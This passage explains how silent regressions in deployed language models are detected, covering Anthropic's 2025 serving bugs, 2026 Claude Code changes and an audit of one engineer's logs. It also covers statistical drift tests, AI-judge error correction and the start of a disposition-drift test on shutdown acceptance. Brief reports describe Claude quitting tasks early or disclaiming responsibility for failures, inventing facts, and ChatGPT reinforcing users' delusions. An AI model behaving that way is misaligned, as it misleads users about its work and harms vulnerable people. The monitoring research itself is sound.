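| Bug | Introduced | Repaired | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 |
| The likeliest token sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

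The first bug sent some short requests to servers configured for inputs of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, caused many more short requests to be misrouted. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some users had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

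Unlike the first bug, the second produced visibly wrong answers. A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally made Claude assign a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. A single such answer proves that something is broken, and software can search every answer for stray characters. Anthropic has since added a test for such characters to its release process.

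Misrouted requests left no such trace. A weak answer from the wrong server looks much like the weak answers the right server sometimes gives, so the fault shows only in the average.

The third bug falls between these two. Claude picks each token at random from the likely candidates, and on TPU servers several chips share the calculation. Some steps ran at a higher numerical precision than others and could give different results for which token was most likely. When they did, that token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024, and they removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and failures could depend on whether debugging tools were switched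 on. An answer containing a second-choice word can still read normally. Anthropic never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

### Why tests and complaints missed them

Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then gives the new version to a small "canary" group of users. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Tests before a release also can't detect a fault that grows afterwards, as the routing bug did when engineers changed the load balancing.

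Anthropic doesn't explain why the canary releases failed to detect the degradation, but a plausible reason is that the canary groups were too small. Suppose a group sends 10,000 requests, of which 30% normally fail, and a bug makes 0.8% of the requests 20 percentage points more likely to fail. The bug would add 16 failures on average to the usual 3,000, which would be hard to notice because chance alone typically moves the total by about 46 in either direction.

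Complaints were hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose each user gives Claude 20 tasks, and Claude normally succeeds at 70% of them but at only 50% for users stuck on a wrong server. About 59% of the affected users will see ten or more failures, but so will 4.8% of everyone else. If the bug affects 0.8% of users, the number who see that many failures rises by only 9%, and ten out of eleven of them are unaffected by the bug. If it affects 16%, the number nearly triples, and 70% of those users are affected. This fits Anthropic's account, in which the early reports looked like normal variation and only the more frequent reports in late August led to an investigation.

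Privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limit engineers' access to conversations that users haven't reported. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports contradicted each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

### How a fault disappears in the average

The same illustrative success rates, 70% normally and 50% for affected requests, show how large a sample the overall average needs. If a share s of requests is affected, average success falls by only 20 × s points. The two-period formula then gives the number of scored requests needed in each period for 80% power:

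| Requests affected | Fall in average success | Scored requests per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 0.036 points | 25 million |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | 1.3 million |
| 16% | 3.2 points | 3,300 |
| 100% | 20 points | 90 |

A fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes about 400 times as many observations to detect. Even a perfect record of the earlier period would only halve the 1.3 million observations needed.

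Even an operator who could score that many requests would have trouble interpreting the result. The agent in the earlier example succeeds at 71.3% of SQL tasks and 33.5% of Bash tasks, so moving 0.4% of all runs from SQL to Bash lowers its average by about 0.15 points. A change that small in what users ask for would look almost exactly like the routing bug of early August, however large the sample.

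### Comparing servers, versions and users

If the operator records which server handled each request, it can compare types of server directly, and results from healthy servers no longer dilute the fault. Distinguishing a 50% success rate on one type of server from 70% on another takes about 90 scored requests from each, or about 250 if the requests come in conversations of ten and scores within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. Both samples come from the same days, so a general change in traffic affects both and largely cancels out.

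The operator doesn't know in advance which comparison will matter. But checking 50 of them with a Bonferroni correction only raises the requirement from 90 requests per group to about 200, far fewer than the 1.3 million needed with a single average over all requests.

The groups also have to be comparable. The servers for long inputs normally handled long requests, which may be harder, so the right comparison in August 2025 was between short requests on the two types of server. Sending a fixed set of test questions to each type would avoid this problem. Anthropic announced it would run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, which could catch routing errors if the tests reach every type of server.

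OpenAI's engineers used such comparisons in October 2025, after complaints about their coding agent, Codex. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that neither the team's own use nor its main product metrics had shown a problem. The team fitted models to predict whether users would keep using the product, based on features of their requests such as the hardware, server cluster, software version and subscription plan. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older hardware did slightly worse, and the data on continued use gave this some support, so the team removed that hardware.

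That investigation found several smaller causes rather than one large one. One was a bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Another was a change in how people used the product. When a session grows too long, Codex replaces the conversation with a summary, and it performs worse after each further summary. A growing share of sessions used this feature, so average quality could fall even if the software did not change.

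### Three changes to Claude Code

Problems in the product built around the model caused the 2026 episode. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, programmers who called the models directly through the company's programming interface (API) were unaffected.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Users who kept the default |
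| Repeated clearing of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sessions resumed after an hour or more |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Claude Code sometimes reasoned for so long that it appeared frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Most users kept the new default, even after the company made the setting easier to find. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, and the company accepted this in exchange for much shorter waits, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) states that internal tests caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one.

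The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. It also stores the processed conversation for a while, which makes the next request cheaper. After a long break, the stored copy has expired and the model has to process everything again. InfoQ reports that, according to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, one message sent after an hour's break in a very long conversation could use up much of a user's allowance. Anthropic therefore meant to remove old reasoning once, when a user came back. Instead, the software removed all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

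The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and daily use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated internal changes made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.

Users' exposure to this bug varied widely. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such idle sessions on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. If the bug lowered scores by 20 points in resumed sessions, the average for a user who did half their work in such sessions would have fallen by ten points, while a user who always started new sessions would have seen no drop. If resumed sessions made up 5% of the total, the overall average would have fallen by one point, which takes about 33,000 scored sessions per period to detect. Comparing only resumed sessions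 from before and after 26 March would have taken about 90 per period.

The third change added an instruction to the system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

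If that means three percentage points from a base of 70%, detecting it takes about 3,800 tasks with each version of the prompt. If both versions get the same tasks and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,900 are enough. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the evaluation. Testing many lines on many evaluations also raises the odds that at least one test shows a drop by chance, though both models showed this drop, which is somewhat reassuring. Removing the line had little downside, so acting on moderate evidence made sense.

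None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April. If they were the only causes, success rates should have recovered in those days and fallen again afterwards. Anthropic's account does not include the daily figures needed to check this.

Anthropic has promised to gradually roll out changes that might reduce the model's intelligence and to run broad evaluations for every change to the system prompt. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. A gradual rollout helps most if the company chooses the first users at random, because it can then compare the old and new versions on the same days. A fault limited to resumed sessions would still be diluted by the other sessions in each group.

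Some of the press evidence for users' complaints was weak. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests in which Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. Because these are different models, the comparison is little evidence of a decline within a month. Even for the same model, detecting a one-point difference would take about 39,000 tasks per period. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Users had better grounds for complaint than that response suggested, but Anthropic couldn't tell from weeks of complaints which of its changes was at fault.

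### An audit of one engineer's logs

In early April, before Anthropic published its findings, a user posted a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* traced the account to Stella Laurenzo, AMD's senior director of AI. The complaint contained an audit of 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls, dated from 30 January to 1 April. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the audit from the logs of an engineer, Ben Vanik. His copy is benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

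The main finding was that Claude had stopped reading code before changing it:

| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

Chance can't explain the difference between 6.2% and 33.7%. About 30 independent edits per period would be enough to tell those rates apart, and even the first period, by far the smallest, had about 1,160. Edits within a session are correlated, but hardly by enough to matter here. The audit therefore established that Claude's behaviour in these logs changed a great deal. It didn't measure how often the finished code worked, so the evidence that quality fell is indirect. The interruptions come closest to direct evidence, since each one records a moment when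 the user saw something wrong and stopped it, but a user who already distrusts the tool may also watch it more closely and so interrupt more often.

The dates don't support InfoQ's claim that the symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes. The audit's weekly figures show that reads per edit had already fallen from 6.6 to 3.2 by the week of 23 February, before the first of the three changes. That is about three quarters of the total fall to 2.0. The reasoning bug began only a week before the logs end, and the length limit came two weeks after they end.

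The engineer also changed how he worked during those months. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time. In early March he increased this to between five and ten or more, across ten projects, and in March as a whole a quarter of the requests came from subagents, which are agents started by other agents. When one agent reads a file and another edits it, the number of reads per edit can change even if the work is just as careful. The baseline is also short because the detailed January logs, which held much of his work, were lost.

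The model may have changed as well, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February. *Claude Code EAP Report* (Christie, 2026) compared it with Opus 4.5 over 2,837 of one user's tasks and found that Opus 4.6 made 44% more tool calls per task. A new model can therefore shift measures of this kind even if its work is no worse.

Some of the audit's other figures are unreliable. It reports an 80-fold rise in requests to the model, from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March. But the user typed 5,608 prompts in February, and a prompt normally triggers at least one request, so most of February's requests must be missing from the count.

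The audit also relies on a script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disclaim responsibility for a failure. It went off 173 times after 8 March and never before. The engineer had built its list of phrases from incidents as they occurred, so the earlier zero may only mean that the script didn't exist yet. Searching the old logs for the same phrases would be a fairer test, though still a biased one, because the phrases came from the later period. (The totals don't agree either. The daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149.)

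### Reasoning hidden from view

The audit attributed the decline to shorter reasoning, which users could no longer see because a new setting removed Claude's reasoning from the logs. The rollout coincided with the reported drop in quality. The setting hid 1.5% of the reasoning blocks on 5 March, more than half on 8 March, and all of them from 12 March. The audit dated the start of the worst period to 8 March.

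Cherny, who posts as bcherny, replied that the setting was "a UI-only change" that hid the reasoning from users but did not affect how much the model reasoned. He added that Claude had analysed logs without visible reasoning and might not have detected that the reasoning had still taken place.

The audit had tried to allow for this. Each block carries a coded signature, and in the 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. The audit therefore used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden blocks:

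| Period | Estimated median length of reasoning (characters) |
|---|---|
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 |
| Late February | 720 |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 |
| From 12 March | 600 |

These estimates support the audit's claim that the reasoning had already become much shorter in February, when all of it was still visible. They also support Cherny, because hiding the reasoning in March made almost no difference.

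The last figure is less certain than the others because the logs after 12 March contain no text to compare with the signatures, as they did for the earlier periods. If the new setting also altered the signatures, every later estimate would be off by an unknown amount. From 5 to 11 March, some blocks were visible and others hidden. Comparing the signatures of the two groups on the same days would have shown whether the setting affected them, but the audit doesn't include that comparison.

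It does claim that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. As evidence, it reports that the highest hourly median signature length was 2.6 times the lowest before the reasoning was hidden and 8.8 times the lowest afterwards. But the highest median in the later period, at 1 a.m., comes from 13 blocks, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., from 50. Every other hour has at least 278. Without those two hours, the later ratio is also 2.6.

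Cherny named two changes that might have contributed to the decline in February. The first was adaptive thinking, Anthropic's term for a mode in which the model sets how long it reasons. It came with the release of Opus 4.6, which he dated to 9 February. The second was a lower default effort level, which he dated to 3 March, a day before the date Anthropic later gave. The audit's author replied that he had set effort to the maximum and turned adaptive thinking off. If he had used those settings throughout, neither change explains his results, but he didn't say when he started using them.

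Adaptive thinking may still have caused trouble for others. In a later comment, Cherny described five sessions that another user had submitted. All their requests used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. The turns in which Claude invented facts, such as a list of software packages, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that the model was giving some turns too little reasoning. The user had picked these sessions because they were bad, so they can suggest a cause but can't show how common it was. The same user also reported that switching adaptive thinking off had not helped. Anthropic's published list of three causes doesn't include adaptive thinking.

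The auditor also believed that Anthropic had limited reasoning only for subscribers. Another participant in the discussion asked whether he had run the same prompts through both a subscription and the API, with the same settings. That comparison would have tested the claim directly, without relying on lost logs or a baseline from two months earlier.

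## Detecting silent model changes from outside

The engineer couldn't tell from his logs whether Claude had changed, because his own way of working changed in the same weeks. An outsider can avoid this problem by sending a model the same prompts at regular intervals and comparing the answers.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered both versions under separate labels, so the updates were public, but their effects were unknown. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June.

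The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", without either really checking. They explained that a model acquires its abilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, and that cheaper fine-tuning afterwards often changes its behaviour. A model can therefore keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt.

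Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Someone who called every number ending in an even digit or a 5 composite, and every other number prime, would also score about 84%, because about two thirds of the composite numbers in the range tested have those endings. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts. The revised figures show a large change in behaviour, but they don't show that GPT-4 lost an ability to test for primes.

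On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10% in the June version, which had started to put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, 70% passed, so the code itself had improved. The June answers were more useful to a programmer reading them, but software that ran them directly would have failed on most of them.

Chen and colleagues also gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Between runs, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed. Between the two versions, 27% differed. Any test for model changes needs a baseline like this to distinguish them from ordinary variation between runs.

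### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) frames the problem as a statistical test of whether two sets of responses come from the same distribution. One set comes from the endpoint today, and the other comes from a reference, which can be the model's published weights or the endpoint's own earlier responses. The test does not require anyone to grade the answers.

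Their test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (or the same character), and calculates

D = (average matches within the old set) + (average matches within the new set) − 2 × (average matches between the sets)

If nothing has changed, an old answer resembles a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and D is close to zero. If answers match at six positions on average within each set but at only five between the sets, D is 6 + 6 − (2 × 5) = 2. A permutation test checks whether chance could explain a value this large. It mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

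With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) measured its power against quantization of a smaller model at below 20%, often barely above the false alarm rate. The rank-based uniformity test described earlier was a later attempt at the same problem.

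### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Sampled text is an inefficient way to detect a small change. Suppose an update raises the probability of one token from 50% to 51%. By the two-period formula, detecting this by counting how often the token appears would take about 39,000 requests in each period. Some endpoints also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These vary a little between identical requests because servers process requests in changing batches and on different chips. But if they vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 requests per period are enough to detect the same change.

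Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, built a monitor on this idea:

1. It sends the one-letter prompt "x" and requests a single token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens.
2. It collects several such responses from each of two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one response's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher.
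4. It averages each token's log probability within each period and takes the mean absolute difference over all m tokens:

S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

5. It runs a permutation test on S.

For example, if the averages for three tokens differ by 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, S is 0.10. If 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value at least that large, the p-value is 0.003. A meaningless prompt works because fine-tuning and quantization typically change all of a model's weights, which shifts its answers to almost any prompt.

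The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. Some were trained further on 1 to 512 conversations, and others had some weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The AUC (called AUROC earlier) measures how well each method told altered models from unaltered ones.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
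| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. The costs are for one round of prompts an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. Each test in the benchmark compared two sets of ten rounds, so a monitor would reach this accuracy about ten hours after a change. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less than full fine-tuning does.

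Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints from ten providers, hourly, for more than four months. That is about 4,500 tests a day, which at the usual 5% significance level would produce more than 200 false alarms. The researchers therefore raised an alarm only when S, calculated from two successive 24-hour windows, exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. These strict criteria made the field monitor much less sensitive than the benchmark suggests.

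It found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, two of which appeared in both the free and the paid version of an endpoint. Of the 37 changes, 34 were in open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served open models, but those endpoints also changed more often. If all OpenAI, xAI and Azure endpoints served closed models, the open ones had 34 changes in about 31 endpoint-years of monitoring, and the closed ones had three in about 11. Published weights don't change by themselves, so the hosts must have swapped the model or altered something else, such as the software, hardware or numerical precision.

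The researchers contacted four providers, and none confirmed a specific change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

### Endpoints that reveal no probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only the text of the answer. The researchers look for prompts on which the two most likely tokens are almost equally likely. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so that the model always gives the most likely token. When two tokens are nearly tied, tiny rounding differences decide which one the model gives, and repeated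 requests produce both.

Even a very small change to the model breaks such a tie between two tokens. Suppose an update raises one token's score by 0.01 relative to the other's. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is almost undetectable. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%.

To find near ties, the method (B3IT) sends random short prompts three times each and keeps those whose answers differ. This takes fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. It then collects 50 reference answers to each of five such prompts. Every later check requests three new answers to each prompt, or 15 in all, and compares how often each token appears in the new and reference answers. One prompt would not be enough, because an unchanged model with a 50:50 tie gives three identical answers a quarter of the time. It does so on all five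 prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly monitoring that cost $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, adapted to zero temperature, reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT needs new near ties after each change, because the old ones no longer hold.

In a field test, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. The rule ignored changes that lasted less than four days. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to catch this way. When Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of requests, only about one check in nine would have included an affected answer.

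Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same fixed prompts for every endpoint. A fingerprint consists of 800 very short answers, which the system converts into embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together). It compares two fingerprints by their energy distance, summed over the prompts:

E = 2 × (average distance between old and new answers) − (average distance within the old) − (average distance within the new)

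A permutation test gives a p-value for each new fingerprint. The system then combines the evidence over time using e-values, so a change too small to detect in one comparison can still trigger an alarm later. After an alarm, the newest fingerprint becomes the baseline.

In controlled tests, the system detected changes of model family, model version, serving software and numerical precision at the first fingerprint after the change. It needed 18 hourly fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues give no false alarm rate. In November 2025, their live monitor found no change in the Kimi K2 model as served by its developer, Moonshot, but raised an alarm at nearly every fingerprint from another host, DeepInfra. DeepInfra's answers probably varied all the time, for example because it spread requests over different machines, rather than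 because it replaced the model every few hours. *KBF* (2026) argues that such variation makes comparing an endpoint with its own past a poor way to monitor resellers.

Swapping the whole model is easier to detect. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they prefer (GPT-4o favours 7, for example), and these preferences help to tell them apart. An audit takes 50 answers to each of five prompts and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, not counting 5,000 answers collected once from a trusted endpoint. For the four models they studied most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct.

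The test uses chi-square to compare the answers to each prompt, then combines the five p-values by averaging tan(π(0.5 − p)). This keeps the other prompts from diluting the evidence from one informative prompt. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

### Detecting change and detecting harm

An alarm from any of these tests doesn't mean that the answers got worse. At one endpoint in the log probability study, the reported tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a harmless change in how the software splits text. Another host, Parasail, confirmed after an alarm that it had switched hardware because a machine had failed. Gao and colleagues found that the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy on programming problems differed.

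Finding out whether quality fell takes far more data than detecting that a model changed, which B3IT does with 15 ungraded requests per check. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, while 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer was right in one of the two months, 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. At those rates, detecting the net fall with 80% power takes about 530 questions, answered by both versions and graded.

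The cheap tests are therefore most useful for deciding when to run an expensive one. *RADE* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for an operator's own updates. It measures how often a new version handles a request differently, for example by refusing a question that the old version answered:

D = P(new version's type of response ≠ old version's)

A value above zero is not a failure in itself, but it identifies the requests that someone should inspect.

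Another option is to run a small ability test every day. *GardenBench* (2026) recorded a slight drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's performance between 26 and 27 July 2026, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the deployed model. The timing suggests a connection, but scores on this test fluctuate from day to day, so one slight drop is weak evidence.

Ability tests miss other kinds of harm. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies, mania and similar subjects, and graded every reply for behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion. This revealed the reversal in ChatGPT-5 mentioned at the start. They also found nearly twice as much harmful behaviour from ChatGPT-4o through the programming interface as in the chat app. Monitoring the interface may therefore reveal little about what app users experience. Similarly,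 a monitor on Anthropic's programming interface would have missed all three changes to Claude Code in 2026.

Whether an alarm is false depends on the purpose of the test. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave unchanged models an additional system prompt of the kind that providers often add. Model equality testing reported a different model in 67% of cases, and the rank-based uniformity test in 53%. Their own test, which records which of several equivalent tools a model picks, did so in only 7%, and it still distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. This is an advantage for someone who suspects a swapped model. But a system prompt can make answers worse, as the length limit in Claude Code apparently did, so a user who cares about quality may prefer the more sensitive tests.

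Fixed prompts also can't reveal failures caused by a change in users. In the earlier example of a coding agent whose users brought more Bash tasks, every test in this section would have shown no change in the model. An operator has to watch real traffic to notice such problems. *Evaluation Blindness* recommends tracking the length of answers, their similarity to earlier ones, task-specific measures of quality and the age of retrieved documents. Fixed prompts can still help identify the cause. If quality falls on real traffic while the answers to the fixed prompts stay the same, the cause is more likely to be the users' requests than the model.

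### Version records and reforecasts

Weather services know when their models change because they make and record the changes themselves. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, for example, numbers each version of its forecasting system. It also runs the current version on starting dates from the past 20 years to produce what meteorologists call reforecasts. Because the weather that followed those dates is already known, the centre can measure a new version's errors without waiting years for new outcomes. Reforecasts can therefore show whether a change made forecasts worse, whereas the tests above detect only that the model changed.

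Users of AI models have no comparable version record. OpenAI's interface can return a code meant to identify the configuration behind each answer. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt 69,600 times between March and May 2026, under six model names. Even the four dated versions, which are supposed to stay fixed, returned between 37 and 163 different codes each. One of them was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in which log probability tracking had found no change between June and December 2025. The periods differ, but most of the codes probably reflect details of the infrastructure that hardly affect the answers. Because the code changes so often, users can't rely on it to decide when to repeat their tests, and OpenAI now marks it as deprecated. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that regulators have a related problem,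 because the model a company describes in its compliance documents may not be the one it serves.

Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run models on secure hardware that attaches signed proof of the exact configuration to each answer. This would give users a reliable version record, but only if providers cooperate.

Operators can make their own reforecasts by saving past questions with their outcomes and putting the questions to a new version before they switch. This works less well than in meteorology because a newer language model's training data may include the outcomes, as the cancer-trial study showed, whereas a weather model based on physical equations isn't trained on past weather. The old version may also be unavailable by then. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months. An operator who wants to compare the two versions question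 by question therefore has to save the old one's answers while it is still running.

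## Fixed test questions scored by an AI judge

Saved questions and answers are of little use until someone grades them. Bickel and Kim could check rain forecasts against a gauge, but no instrument measures whether medical advice was sound or a refusal was appropriate. People can grade such answers, but this is slow and costs money, so many operators use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) helped establish the practice.

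AI judges are not fully reliable. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 compared pairs of chatbot answers and agreed with the human preference only 68% of the time. Some of that disagreement reflects differences in taste, but judges also make mistakes on questions with a definite answer.

### How a judge's errors distort a rate

A judge can reject a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge passes a share

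p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers (sensitivity 0.9) and fails 70% of wrong ones (specificity 0.7). This judge would pass 60% of the answers from a system that is right 50% of the time, and 84% from a system that is right 90% of the time. The two kinds of error cancel out only when a system is right 75% of the time, so the judge overstates accuracy below that level and understates it above.

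Solving the equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

If the judge passes 60%, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. To estimate q₁ and q₀, the operator needs a calibration sample that both people and the judge have graded.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it also magnifies random error. With n judged answers, and m₁ right and m₀ wrong answers in the calibration sample, the variance of the corrected rate is

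[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / J²

With 1,000 judged answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the 95% margin in the example is about 10 points either way. If people had instead graded 200 random answers from the system and ignored the judge, the margin would have been about 7 points.

A judge has to be fairly accurate before it saves any human work. According to Lee and colleagues, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, when half the answers are right. If both are 0.9, the judge helps only when between 17% and 83% of the answers are right. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

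Rare faults are especially hard to measure this way. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 to find similar pairs among 65,704. Such a judge would flag about 3.2% of pairs even if none were similar. An operator who used it to look for a fault that occurs in 1% of answers would get more than three false alarms for every real case. The 3.2% is uncertain because it comes from three errors in 94 calibration pairs.

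### Measuring the precision of a drift test

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026), Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University checked a drift test as one would check a laboratory scale, which should give the same reading twice for the same object and the right reading for a known weight.

Kaplan's questions test a model's disposition, meaning its stable tendencies in behavior. Thirty test whether the model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions comes in six paraphrases. Another 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. Kaplan gave the questions to two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. A larger Llama model classified the replies, counting hedged ones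 as not aligned.

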